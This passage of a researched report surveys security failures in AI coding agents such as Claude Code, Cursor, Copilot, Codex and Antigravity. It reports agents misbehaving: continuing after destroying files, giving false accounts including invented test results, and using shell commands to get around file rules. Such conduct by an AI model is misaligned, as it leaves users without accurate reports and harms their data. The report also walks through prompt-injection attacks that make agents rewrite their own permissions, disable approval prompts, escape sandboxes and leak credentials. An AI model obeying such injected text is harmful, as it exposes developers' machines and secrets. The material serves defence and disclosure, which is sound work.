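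The wording of the trust prompt varies a good deal. In May 2026, the security company Adversa AI compared the terminal versions of four products in *TrustFall*. Once the user agreed to the prompt, all four started the MCP servers that the project defined, and all four had "yes" selected by default.

| Product | Dialog warns about MCP servers | Dialog lists them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
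| Copilot CLI | No | No |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |

Claude Code's trust dialog was more informative before version 2.1, when it included a warning that the project's MCP configuration could execute code and an option to trust the folder with MCP turned off. In the later version, users are asked whether they created or trust the project, and told that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". That wording understates what they are allowing, because an MCP server is an ordinary program with the user's full permissions and can also reach files elsewhere on the computer.

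Gemini CLI does better. Its dialog names the MCP servers and flags project settings that would approve tools automatically or disable the sandbox. But the user may not be able to tell what a program does from its name and configuration.

In VS Code, trust applies to a folder's location, so it also covers files added later. A project downloaded into a trusted parent folder is trusted automatically, and so are new files that arrive with an update. Wiz lists a malicious pull request to a popular project among the ways its attack could reach a developer. A developer who opens that pull request to review it could run a stranger's code even if the project's owners are trustworthy.

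VS Code's developers cannot state exactly what trusting a folder allows. In the February discussion, critics complained that the dialog warned only that the editor "may" execute files. Imms answered that "may" was correct because extensions also act on the trust decision, and the core editor lacks information about what each one will do. That explanation is fair, but if the editor cannot list what will run, users cannot be expected to know either, so they are consenting to a general risk.

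The vendors' case is stronger on other points. Somebody has to judge whether a project's author means well, and the user can do that better than a program. Imms argued that turning off automatic tasks would leave anyone who trusted a hostile project exposed in other ways, and Datadog's results support him. Separate prompts for every feature were tried before 2021 and worked badly. Users also ask for fewer prompts. In the Cursor forum thread *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, a user who works across many folders asked for a way to trust all of them automatically. Imms keeps the projects he trusts in one folder and unfamiliar ones in another, which takes little effort.

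Other participants in the discussion replied that many people will click through the warning without understanding its implications. One had used VS Code for years and still could not define Restricted Mode. Others described opening unfamiliar folders under time pressure, to read a log or change a line. Imms agreed that the dialog did not suit these uses and filed requests to reword it and to stop showing it in temporary folders. By then, criminals had used such dialogs to run project tasks on developers' machines.

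Anthropic takes the firmest position, that accepting the dialog is consent to the project's entire configuration, and it declined Adversa's report on that ground. Claude Code does not apply this principle consistently. If a project's settings would turn off its permission checks, a second warning in red appears after the folder dialog, with refusal selected by default. Anthropic told Adversa that the two cases concern different surfaces and that the extra warning is an additional layer of defense. Even so, its designers evidently thought that accepting the folder dialog was not enough consent for at least one dangerous setting. Amazon reached the same conclusion about MCP servers, and OpenAI about hooks.

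The defense holds in part. A user who trusts a stranger's project after a clear warning, with a workable alternative, has accepted some responsibility for the result. But they have not knowingly agreed to run a program that the dialog did not mention, and the vendor could have named it or asked about it separately. Datadog advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. These precautions limit the damage from trusting a malicious project, which better wording cannot do. Imms also agreed with commenters who wanted better isolation, and said that an early, optional form of sandboxing had just reached VS Code's test builds.

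## Why do limits on file access fail?

The vendor can confine the agent to the project folder, so a developer can trust a project without giving its author access to the whole computer. In Mindgard's attack on Antigravity, the setting meant to enforce this limit had no effect. Other attacks succeeded even where the limit worked, because changing a file inside the project was enough to make another program run an attacker's code.

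### What agents may read and write by default

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares how six products control file access. It distinguishes rules for the built-in file tools, filters on shell commands, and sandboxes around those commands. The harness runs the built-in tools itself, so it can check each path before it opens a file. The table gives the default rules for those tools. The Claude Code entries come from Anthropic's documentation, and most of the Codex entry comes from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. All five products in the table read files inside the project without asking.

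| Product | Writing inside the project | Reading outside it | Writing outside it | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Auto mode (default) | No routine prompt | No routine prompt | No routine prompt | Anthropic, November 24, 2026 |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Asks | Asks | Asks | Anthropic, November 24, 2026 |
| Codex CLI | Allowed | Asks | Asks | OpenAI, June 7, 2026; Zhong and colleagues for reading |
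| Cursor | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Zhong and colleagues, 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refused | Refused | Zhong and colleagues, 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Asks | Refused | Refused | Zhong and colleagues, 2026 |

In Auto mode, Claude Code's classifier can still block an action. Cursor's file tools have the widest reach. Its users can list files that the agent should not access, but Zhong and colleagues describe this protection as best effort. They also report that Codex blocks writes outside the project, whereas OpenAI says it prompts the user for approval.

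These rules govern the harness's own tools, but an agent can also run shell commands, which can open files themselves. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's file rules cover its file tools and the common file commands it recognizes, but not, for example, a Python script that opens a file. In June 2026, Anthropic's documentation called the limit on writing "a clear security boundary". By November, it described the boundary as "a permission prompt" and warned that a command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. Users can now make the file tools refuse every path outside the project, but they need a sandbox to restrict commands in the same way.

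Codex and Cursor run shell commands in a sandbox by default. If a command fails there, they offer to rerun it without the sandbox. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code leave the sandbox off until the user enables it, and OpenCode, an open-source terminal agent, has none. Vendors have a practical reason not to block all access outside the project, since programs read the user's configuration files, package managers write to shared folders, and many developers work across several folders at once.

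### Agents that could change their own permissions

Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp kept its command allowlist and its list of MCP servers in the user's VS Code settings file. That file is in the user's private folder, outside any project, which is normally safer because most agents can work only in the project folder. Amp, however, could write outside the project without approval.

In Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, Rehberger hid instructions in a source file, and the agent followed them by adding an MCP server to the settings. Amp started the server's program immediately. The agent could also have extended its own allowlist, which would have let hostile commands run without user approval. Rehberger reported the flaw in early July 2025, and Sourcegraph fixed it within days.

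A rule on file access would have stopped this attack, but the underlying mistake was letting the agent edit its own permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies the Amp case as a failure of tamper resistance. Every secure system has a trusted part, which includes the security policy and the component that uses it to approve or reject each action. The model is outside that part, so its requests should not be able to change the policy.

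GitHub Copilot had a similar weakness inside the project folder. In mid-2025, its agent in VS Code could create and change project files without approval, and it saved the edits to disk immediately. One of those files holds the project's editor settings, where an experimental option could turn off every approval prompt. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes an attack in which injected text made the agent turn on that option. The change took effect immediately, and the agent could then run any command. The ordinary release of VS Code included the option on Windows, macOS and Linux.

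The agent wrote only inside the project, so a rule against writing outside it would not have helped. Rehberger reported the flaw on June 29, 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the issue and released a fix in August. The flaw became CVE-2025-53773, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) lists its severity score as 7.8. Microsoft's separate Visual Studio product also needed a fix. GCVE's public vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-53773*, lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 until 17.14.12.

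Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzouk also found the Copilot flaw independently. Rehberger found the same design in Amazon's Kiro, which could write files without approval and kept its command allowlist in a project settings file (Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*). In July 2026, the security company Intezer (2026) reported that text on a web page could still lead Kiro to change its own MCP settings without asking.

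When developers use several agents on one project, the agents' settings are often stored together in the project folder, so an agent that cannot change its own permissions may be able to change another's. Rehberger would prefer that agents get a person's approval before changing any file, an option some editors offered. That would prevent these attacks only if the person recognized the dangerous edit among the ordinary ones.

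### The editor underneath the agent

Marzouk published a much larger study, IDEsaster, in December 2025. Over six months, he found more than 30 flaws in AI-powered IDEs and coding assistants that plug into editors, and 24 of the flaws received CVEs. Every product he tested was vulnerable.

Marzouk argues that vendors' threat models, which describe who might attack a product and which parts they could misuse, covered the AI model and the agent's tools but left out the underlying editor. In his view, vendors considered the editor's features safe because they had existed for years. Once an agent can write to the editor's settings files, as in Mindgard's attack, anyone who can influence the agent can choose which programs the editor starts.

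One of his two settings cases uses such a feature. The agent places hostile code in an ordinary project file, then changes an editor setting that names the program for a routine job, such as checking the code for errors. As with Cursor's automatic tasks, no approval prompt appears, because the editor itself starts the program as part of its normal work.

The attack resembles the one on Copilot, but there the agent changed one of Copilot's own settings, so the attack worked only against that product. In Marzouk's case the setting belongs to the editor, so the same weakness can affect every agent built on that editor, and fixing one product leaves the others exposed.

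The other settings case involves projects with several folders, which VS Code can open as one workspace with its settings in a separate workspace file. If a vendor protected only the usual settings file, an agent could edit the workspace file and again make the editor run a program. In a further case, the editor fetches a remote schema, which leaks data instead of running code.

The figure of 100% means that at least one attack worked against each product, not that every attack worked against all of them. Marzouk chose the products from among well-known ones rather than at random, so the figure describes his list and not the whole market. Many of the products are forks of VS Code or extensions for it, so one old feature could produce findings in several of them. The result is still strong evidence for his explanation, because if the flaws had come from isolated programming mistakes, some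 of the products would probably have had no flaws.

### Protecting particular files

Vendors have responded by restricting changes to files that can start programs. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex makes three folders read-only in an otherwise writable project. One holds the records of the version-control program Git, and the other two configure agents. Anthropic says Claude Code never automatically approves changes to a list of protected paths unless the session allows bypassing permissions. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes a similar rule in the data company's coding tool, Cortex Code Desktop, which approves most edits automatically but asks before the agent changes editor settings, Git's records or key project files.

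Such lists would have stopped the Copilot attack, but one difficulty is that developers need the agent to change some of the sensitive files. Snowflake's list includes the file that names a JavaScript project's dependencies, which an agent has to edit whenever it adds a library. Leaving that file off the list would avoid a prompt for each edit but add risk.

Protecting every sensitive file is even harder, and Datadog's objection to listing dangerous settings also applies to files. A developer can install a new extension that reads a file nobody thought to protect. Path checks can also fail, for instance when a symbolic link, an entry that points to another location, leads out of the project.

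A sandbox avoids part of this problem because the operating system enforces its limits however the command is written. But it restricts only what runs inside it, and Pillar Security, a company that secures AI systems, has shown two ways that important actions took place outside the sandbox.

### A search that ran before the checks

Antigravity's Secure Mode, which CyberScoop describes as Google's highest security setting for its agents, restricts network access, blocks writing outside the project and runs commands in a sandbox. Lisichkin (2026), in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, showed that one of the agent's built-in tools could run an attacker's code even in Secure Mode.

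Antigravity treated its tool for finding files by name as a built-in tool and not as a shell command, so the call ran before Secure Mode applied its restrictions. The tool passed the search text to a separate program without checking it, and that program could interpret certain text as an option to run a file instead of finding one. The agent could create files in the project, so it could also supply the file to run.

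Pillar confirmed that the attack worked with Secure Mode on and automatic execution off. The hostile instructions could come from comments in a public project's source file, and once the agent had read them, the user did not have to approve anything. Pillar reported the flaw on January 7, 2026, and Google marked it fixed on February 28. Google paid a bounty in March, and Pillar published its account on April 20.

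The principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every request against its policy. Antigravity's designers divided the agent's actions into commands, which they considered dangerous, and built-in tools, which they considered safe. A tool that starts another program belongs to both groups. Google could fix this tool by validating its input, but because of the division, someone has to examine every built-in tool for the same problem.

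### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) describes seven further issues in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In four of them, the agent stayed within the limits of its sandbox. It wrote a file that it was allowed to write, and a program outside the sandbox later read the file and acted on it.

Three of the four affected Cursor. To find out which copy of Python the project used, a Python extension ran a program that the agent had altered. Cursor protected Git's records only in a folder with the usual name, so the agent could create records under another name that caused the editor's Git extension to run code. Cursor also ran, outside the sandbox, automatic actions listed in a project file that the agent could edit. Cursor has fixed all three. OpenAI's documentation shows that by June 2026 Codex looked up the actual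 location of a project's Git records and protected that location as well.

The fourth issue was in Antigravity, where the editor acted on a project file that the agent had written, despite Secure Mode.

The remaining three issues had other causes. Antigravity's sandbox on macOS permitted everything except a list of forbidden operations, and the list was incomplete. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI let the agent contact a powerful service already running on the developer's machine, and that service could do things the agent could not. Codex also approved a Git command because its name suggested that it only displayed information, although some of its options did more. Tracebit had found in 2025 that Codex correctly separated joined commands before checking them, but separating commands does not show what each one will do.

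Vendors fixed five of the seven issues. Google downgraded both Antigravity reports, saying the issues were hard to exploit because an attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a hostile project. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors had released patches.

Pillar sells software that watches for this kind of handoff between an agent and other programs, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the problem as general. But vendors published advisories for several of the individual flaws, and Codex's maker paid a bounty for a high-severity bug, so the evidence for them doesn't come only from Pillar. Marzouk also made the same general argument after studying editor settings, mostly without considering sandboxes.

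The two studies suggest doing more than lengthening the lists. Cohen and colleagues recommend that helper programs run under the same restrictions as the agent wherever possible, and that products record whether the user, the project or the agent created each file. An editor could then ask the user before acting on anything the agent wrote. Existing extensions would probably need changes for this to work, because their developers assumed that a person had written and reviewed the project's configuration.

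### Damage without an attacker

Limits on file access also have to protect users from an agent's mistakes. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 products. Most were bug reports on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

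The researchers read 100 reports by hand to define categories, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing harm. The damage figures combine the first two groups, so they mix accidents with security research. Prompt injection was a cause in only 21 reports, while in 130 the model took an action that did not match what the user wanted.

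Overwriting or emptying files accounted for 44% of the damage, and deleting them for 39%. The rest was leaked secrets. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because the tilde stands for that folder in a terminal. Another, while installing an MCP server, corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, along with the stored access tokens. An agent asked to find a file in the project searched the whole home folder.

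In 42% of the reports with a known location, the harm extended beyond the project to system files, personal files or secrets. A working limit on access could have prevented much of that harm, but not the damage in the other 58%, which stayed inside the project folder, where the agent needed write access. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let agents write to any file there, and agents with that access overwrote credential files, changed editor settings and discarded uncommitted work.

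Where it was clear whether the damage could be repaired, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but 10% noticed only later.

These percentages do not show how often agents damage files, because people tend to post when something has gone badly wrong and the study does not count the sessions in which nothing happened. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Cursor for 37, but these counts do not rank the products, because they also depend on how many people use each one and where they complain.

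In 77 of the study's reports, the agent used a shell command to do something the rules for built-in tools would have blocked, such as reading a forbidden file. In 52 reports, a filter checked a command's text but missed what the command would do. Many commands can delete a file, so blocking one leaves the others available. An agent trying to finish its task can find these workarounds itself, without an attacker's help.

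Strict limits also caused problems. Sandboxes blocked test suites and software builds, and repeated offers to run a command without the sandbox led users to turn it off. One Cursor user disabled the protection against deletion so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. People may not review such requests reliably, and the study lists the user's approval among the causes in 105 reports.

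Zhong and colleagues conclude that the check belongs in the file system, the part of the operating system through which every program reads and writes files. A check there can detect what a command does, whichever command the agent chose. Their Linux prototype, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after each command so the agent can reverse mistakes, and asks the user before a command reads anything sensitive.

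The researchers tested the system on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents detected and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three remained on hold for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without the system, and interrupted the user less. The researchers designed the tests themselves, and 11 harmful tasks are too few to show how the system would fare against an attacker who knew about it.

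Holding changes back should also help with the problem that Pillar found, because a program outside the sandbox could not act on a file that is not yet on the real disk. But once the user accepts the changes, the editor and its extensions read them as usual, so a hostile setting would take effect unless the user had spotted it among the other edits.

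## How does data leave when the agent can reach the network?

Holding back an agent's changes, as YoloFS does, lets a developer reject a bad edit before it reaches the real files, but it cannot undo a leak. Once a private key leaks, the developer can only revoke and replace it, and leaked source code cannot be made secret again. Vendors therefore also try to control where data can go.

### Three conditions for a leak

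*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes how an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, processes content the attacker can influence, and can communicate with the outside world. Google released Gemini CLI nine days later. It met all three conditions in Tracebit's demonstration, where it could reach access tokens, read a stranger's README, and run shell commands that could contact any server.

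Removing any one condition prevents the attack, because the attack needs all of them. An agent without access to private data has nothing worth stealing. If it reads nothing that an outsider could have written, the outsider cannot give it instructions. If it cannot communicate externally, it may obey hostile instructions and open a key file, but the attacker receives nothing. The condition has to be removed completely, though. Willison distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks and calls that rate a failing grade in web security.

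The first two conditions are hard to remove for a coding agent, because it needs the source code, which is often private, and reads libraries, bug reports and documentation that strangers wrote. The remaining option is to remove its means of sending data out. Willison lists more than a dozen chatbots and assistants that researchers had shown leaking data since April 2023. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route the data had taken. Injected text could still mislead those models, but the attacker could no longer get data by that route.

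Users can open new routes by connecting tools. In an attack that researchers published shortly before Willison's post, GitHub's own MCP server met all three conditions on its own. It could read public bug reports that anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed the private material. All of this happened on GitHub, so a rule against contacting unfamiliar sites would not have stopped the attack.

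Blocking an agent's network access protects secrets but not the machine. The agent can still delete a project or plant a file that another program runs later.

### What the tools allow by default

Codex comes close to removing the third condition for the commands its agent runs. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that the default profile gives commands no network access but lets them read most of the files the user can read. OpenAI acknowledges that keys stored outside the project may be readable, but the lack of network access keeps commands from uploading them directly. It also stops commands from downloading libraries the project needs unless the developer grants extra access.

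Docker Sandboxes, which runs other companies' coding agents inside small virtual machines, blocks network traffic unless a rule permits it. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a Japanese report on a series of articles by Docker, describes how this works. Web requests pass through a proxy, a program on the developer's machine that checks them against the rules. Most other connections need a rule that names the exact address and port, and the sandbox blocks the rest.

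According to Praetorian's *The Security Horizon of Agentic AI*, a researcher at the security company noticed that Claude Code asked permission before fetching pages from some sites but opened others, including the official Python documentation, without asking. The investigation that followed led to a CVE.

| Product | Default for outgoing traffic | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Off | Commands in the sandbox |
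| Docker Sandboxes | Refused unless a rule permits it | All traffic from the sandbox |
| Antigravity (November 2025) | Allowlist | Pages that the agent's browser opens |
| Claude Code | Prompt, except for some sites | The tool that fetches pages |
| Gemini CLI | Open for commands | Nothing, unless the user enables a sandbox |
| VS Code | Open for commands | Nothing, until the user restricts traffic in the optional sandbox |

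"Open" means a command can reach the network once it runs, though the program may still ask the user before running it. The last column matters as much as the default, because a product can block network access for commands but allow it for other features.

### Features that contact a server unnoticed

Outgoing requests can leak data because a web address can contain almost any text after the server's name, and the server normally receives all of it. If an agent puts a stolen key into an address, the key leaks as soon as any program requests that address, even if the server sends nothing back.

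The best-known way for data to leave is through a displayed image. When an agent's answer refers to a picture on another server, the chat window may request the picture automatically. Rehberger and p1njc70r both reported this leak in Antigravity soon after its release. In June 2026, Odson and Morris showed in *Faking the Pipeline* that displaying an image could still leak a secret. They argue that vendors should check the display of remote content as strictly as a command that opens a web address.

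Editors also fetch material to check files for mistakes. A structured data file can give the address of its schema, which describes what the file should contain, and the editor requests the schema from that address. In one case from Marzouk's IDEsaster study, injected text leads the agent to write such a file, and the editor's request can carry private data out even though neither the agent nor the user has opened a web page. The agent only needs to be able to edit files in the project. A network limit on the agent's commands does not apply, because the editor makes the request.

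Commands that seem safe can also use the network. Cybersecurity Help's *OS Command Injection in Claude Code* covers CVE-2025-55284, a flaw in the list of commands that Claude Code treated as safe. An attacker who got hostile text into the model's input could make Claude Code read a file and send the contents over the network without the user's confirmation. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

Extensions add ways for data to leave that the editor's maker did not design. Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular Software Development App Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration* reports that a text-file preview extension with more than 8.5 million downloads could let a hostile file send data to a remote server.

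Willison thinks there are almost limitless ways for data to leave, including through a link that the user clicks. Blocking them one at a time therefore has the same weakness as listing dangerous files.

### The allowlist that came with Antigravity

With an allowlist, the vendor instead lists the places an agent may contact and blocks the rest. In November 2025, PromptArmor, which monitors the AI products its customers use, showed how Antigravity's default allowlist could fail.

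In the demonstration, a developer asks Antigravity to help connect a project to an Oracle service and gives it the address of an online integration guide. The guide contains instructions in print too small to notice. They lead the agent to collect code and cloud credentials from the project, put them into a web address and have its browser open that address. PromptArmor had accepted the settings Antigravity recommended at installation.

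Two default limits should have hindered the theft. The first barred the agent's file-reading tool from files excluded from version control, where developers often store secrets, but the agent read them another way. The second restricted the browser to an allowlist of sites, but Google's default list included a public service that lets anyone create an address and see every request sent to it. The browser sent the credentials to an address on that service, where the attacker could read them.

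The allowlist worked as Google had written it, but approving a domain does not control who can read the data sent there. Developers use request-logging services to test their own programs, which may explain why one was on the list. Users who knew that Antigravity restricted its browser had good reason to feel protected. To discover the risk, they would have had to open the list and recognize the service.

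The attack worked only if the user had turned on the browser tools, one of the product's main features. PromptArmor describes one successful attack chain and gives no success rate. It also found three other leaks that did not need the browser, so removing the logging service from the list would have blocked only one of the ways data could leave.

Choosing more reputable domains gives limited protection, because large services store material for many customers. Willison describes a comparable leak from January 2026 in Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. Superhuman allowed messages to load images from a Google domain that also hosts online forms, and a form can save whatever data a request contains. An email containing injected instructions could make the assistant submit the contents of other emails to an attacker's form. Superhuman fixed this quickly.

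Data can sometimes leave through the vendor's service. Claude Cowork, another of Anthropic's agents, can contact only listed domains by default. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that PromptArmor found that the list included Anthropic's own service and that an attacker could receive files through an account there. Oasis Security's *PromptFiction Claude Desktop Technical Report* describes a similar route out of Anthropic's desktop program, through the company's storage. An agent that depends on a cloud model has to contact its vendor, so removing the vendor's domain from the list is rarely an option. A useful check would have to establish whose account receives the data.

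### Browsers inside the tools

Many AI-powered IDEs now include a browser that the agent can use to preview the application it is building or read documentation. *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that vendors gave these browsers abilities that an ordinary browser would never give a web page. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026) argues more broadly that browsers with agents bring back old web flaws because they separate the agent too weakly from the pages it reads.

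On October 29, 2026, the company Forever Security published a test of the browsers in Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes the design. Ordinary browsers treat every page as hostile and therefore follow three rules:

- a page cannot run commands on the computer;
- a local file cannot read the user's other files;
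- only the browser writes the address bar.

Each vendor had loosened its browser's restrictions so that the agent could preview local projects or read what a tab displayed. The researchers tested whether these changes broke the rules and found one rule broken in each product.

| Product | What an attacker could do | Status on October 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Run a program on the developer's machine | Fixed October 1 |
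| GitHub Copilot | Show a false web address | Fixed October 13 |
| Claude Desktop | Read files elsewhere on the disk | Fixed |
| Codex | Read files elsewhere on the disk | No fix |
| VS Code | Read files elsewhere on the disk | No fix |

The file-reading flaws bear most directly on exfiltration, because a developer who opened one file from a hostile project could have their SSH keys, cloud credentials and access tokens stolen.

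In Cursor, the attack required the page to mislead the agent and the developer to press a key to approve the command, and it did not always work. In Copilot, a page could supply its own address to the program, which checked only that the text looked like an address. The researchers put the address of GitHub's login page above a fake sign-in form. If a developer had typed a password there, the developer rather than the agent would have sent it to the attacker, so limits on the agent's traffic would not have applied.

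One failure in each of the five products shows that the weakness was common among them, but not how often attacks would succeed. Cornelißen points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, which makes the report partly advertising, but finds the technical details well documented. The fixes in Cursor and Copilot support the findings, and another company found a closely related flaw in Anthropic's desktop software.

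Noma Security gave the name SneakPeek to a flaw in Claude Code Desktop. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* explains that the app displayed the project's web-page files in a preview pane. The attacker hid a script in a file that looked like a test coverage report, which shows how much of a program its tests have run. When the developer asked the agent to review or edit the report, the pane displayed it and the script ran without a further prompt. The script could then read private files and send them to an outside server. Anthropic scored the flaw 8.7 under CVSS 4.0.

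The pane blocked scripts, isolated the displayed content, and filtered what that content could load. According to Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek*, the program loaded smaller files with scripts blocked, but saved files above 256 kilobytes to disk and opened them from there, where the protections did not work properly. Testing the pane with a short file would therefore not have revealed the flaw. Noma's researchers got around Anthropic's first patch, and a more complete fix followed in version 1.30096.1. Cybersecurity360 dates the correction to August 2026.

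In SneakPeek, the script stole the data, so the model did not have to follow a hostile instruction. A model that resisted every prompt injection would have displayed the same report. Willison's conditions therefore have to cover the whole program, including its preview panes, not only the tools the model can call.

### Where limits on outgoing traffic help and where they fail

Limits on network traffic are most useful after other defenses have failed. @IT reports Docker's analysis of a Cursor flaw that let an attacker run code after the user approved a harmless-looking command. Docker says the code would still run inside Docker Sandboxes, but it would not find the developer's SSH key files and could contact only permitted destinations. Docker is describing its own product, but it also lists the product's limits. Code in the sandbox cannot copy an SSH key but can use it while the sandbox is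 running, because ordinary work such as publishing changes requires the key. Docker also warns that blocking traffic by default with a long allowlist is closer to permitting everything than it looks.

An agent can also get around network limits by writing a file that a program outside the sandbox then acts on, which is the handoff Pillar exploited. OpenAI acknowledges this for Codex. The enforcement can have bugs too. Cybernews mentions two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox, since fixed, that could have let attackers past its restrictions.

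Some private data has to leave the machine for the product to work. An agent normally identifies itself to its model provider with an API key, a secret code tied to the customer's account, which must go only to the right server to stay safe. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* identified a way to steal these keys through project settings, which anyone with permission to change the project can edit.

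Docker designed its sandboxes to keep the real key out. The agent sends its request without the key, and the proxy on the developer's machine adds it before forwarding the request. Injected text therefore cannot trick the agent into revealing the key.

Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs, a software security company, found a way to take the keys anyway. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* made the flaw public on November 30, 2026. It involved third-party kits, packaged configurations for running an agent. When a developer approved a kit's use of a service, Docker Sandboxes recorded the approved destinations for the key, but the proxy did not enforce them, according to Docker's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026). An attacker who controlled the kit could release an update with a different destination, and the proxy would send the real key there without asking for approval again.

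The virtual machine worked as intended throughout. The trusted program outside it sent the key away because a configuration file had changed, and the attack did not require deceiving a model. Antigravity's file search had run before Secure Mode could check it, and Docker's proxy similarly did not check the destination against the approved list each time it used the key.

According to PCQuest, thirteen services shared the faulty handling, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Kennedy demonstrated the theft with an Anthropic test key. A thief could use a stolen AI model key to run up charges, or a stolen GitHub token to read private source code if the token's permissions allowed it. PCQuest says the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

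Docker's flaw scored 5.6, a medium rating, compared with 8.7 for SneakPeek on the same scale. The attack worked only if a developer had already approved the service and then launched the altered kit. These conditions make an attack on any one developer less likely, but the score does not reflect how many developers use a kit, and one malicious update to a popular kit could reach all of its users.

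Version 0.55.0, released on November 30, makes the proxy enforce the approved destinations. The flaw dates from version 0.43.0. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the logs did not show when the proxy had added a key to a request. Developers who ran third-party kits on the affected versions cannot use those logs to rule out a theft, so replacing the keys is safer.

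## Can the user or the model be relied on to stop an attack?

In the Docker flaw, the proxy sent keys to the wrong place without requiring anyone's approval. In most of the other attacks, a person could have refused a request or the model could have declined to make it. Vendors rely on both safeguards, and researchers have measured how often each fails.

### Prompts that named the wrong file

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on July 8, 2026, describes a test of six assistants: Amazon Q Developer, Augment, Claude Code, Cursor, Antigravity and Windsurf. The researchers built a project containing a symbolic link that looked like an ordinary settings file but pointed to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. When a developer asked the assistant to set up the project, it followed the project's instructions and edited the settings file, which changed the sensitive file. In the demonstration,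 this change let an attacker log in to the machine remotely. All six assistants were vulnerable to some form of the attack.

Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity showed a prompt before the edit, but it displayed the name of the link instead of the file that would change. Amazon Q made the edit first and then offered an Undo button. Augment and Windsurf, which had no fix when Wiz published its findings, also gave the user no effective chance to refuse beforehand.

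Reading the prompts carefully would not have helped, because they left out the information that mattered. The omission was especially clear in Claude Code, where the agent's written reasoning identified the file as a link to a settings file but the prompt showed only the harmless name. Amazon Q's agent also identified the link in its reasoning but made the edit anyway, so the model cannot be relied on to refuse either.

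| Product | Vendor's response | Status on July 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Treated it as a vulnerability | Fixed May 27, CVE-2026-12958 |
| Antigravity | Treated it as a vulnerability | Fixed May 22, CVE under consideration |
| Cursor | Treated it as a vulnerability | Fixed June 5, CVE-2026-50549 |
| Augment | Acknowledged the report and promised an update | No fix |
| Windsurf | Acknowledged the report after almost four months | No fix |
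| Claude Code | Rejected the report | Newer versions warn the user |

ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Mascellino's (2026) *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* advises developers who use Augment or Windsurf to watch for updates.

Anthropic closed the report a day after receiving it. The company argued that the user had confirmed they trusted the folder when starting Claude Code and had then explicitly approved the edit, so the scenario "falls outside of the Claude Code threat model". Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information, and that users cannot judge an edit when the prompt conceals which file it affects.

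The first half of Anthropic's argument, which it also made about Adversa's report, is that trusting a folder means accepting what is in it. That does not settle this case, because Claude Code's Manual mode asks separately about edits outside the project, which would be unnecessary if trusting the folder covered them. The second half is weaker still, since the user approved an edit to one file and the agent changed another. A program can follow a link to its destination before it displays the prompt, without anyone having to judge the project's author. Wiz recommends that vendors do this and warn the user whenever the destination is outside the project.

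Claude Code now does much of this. Wiz found that versions from 2.1.173 onward follow the link and warn before editing a sensitive file. On July 7, Anthropic told Wiz that it had shipped the warning after an internal review, in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists the later 2.1.42 as affected, and neither company explains the discrepancy. Whichever date is right, Anthropic's developers had decided that users needed this information, even though the company told Wiz that the scenario was out of scope.

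### How closely people read prompts

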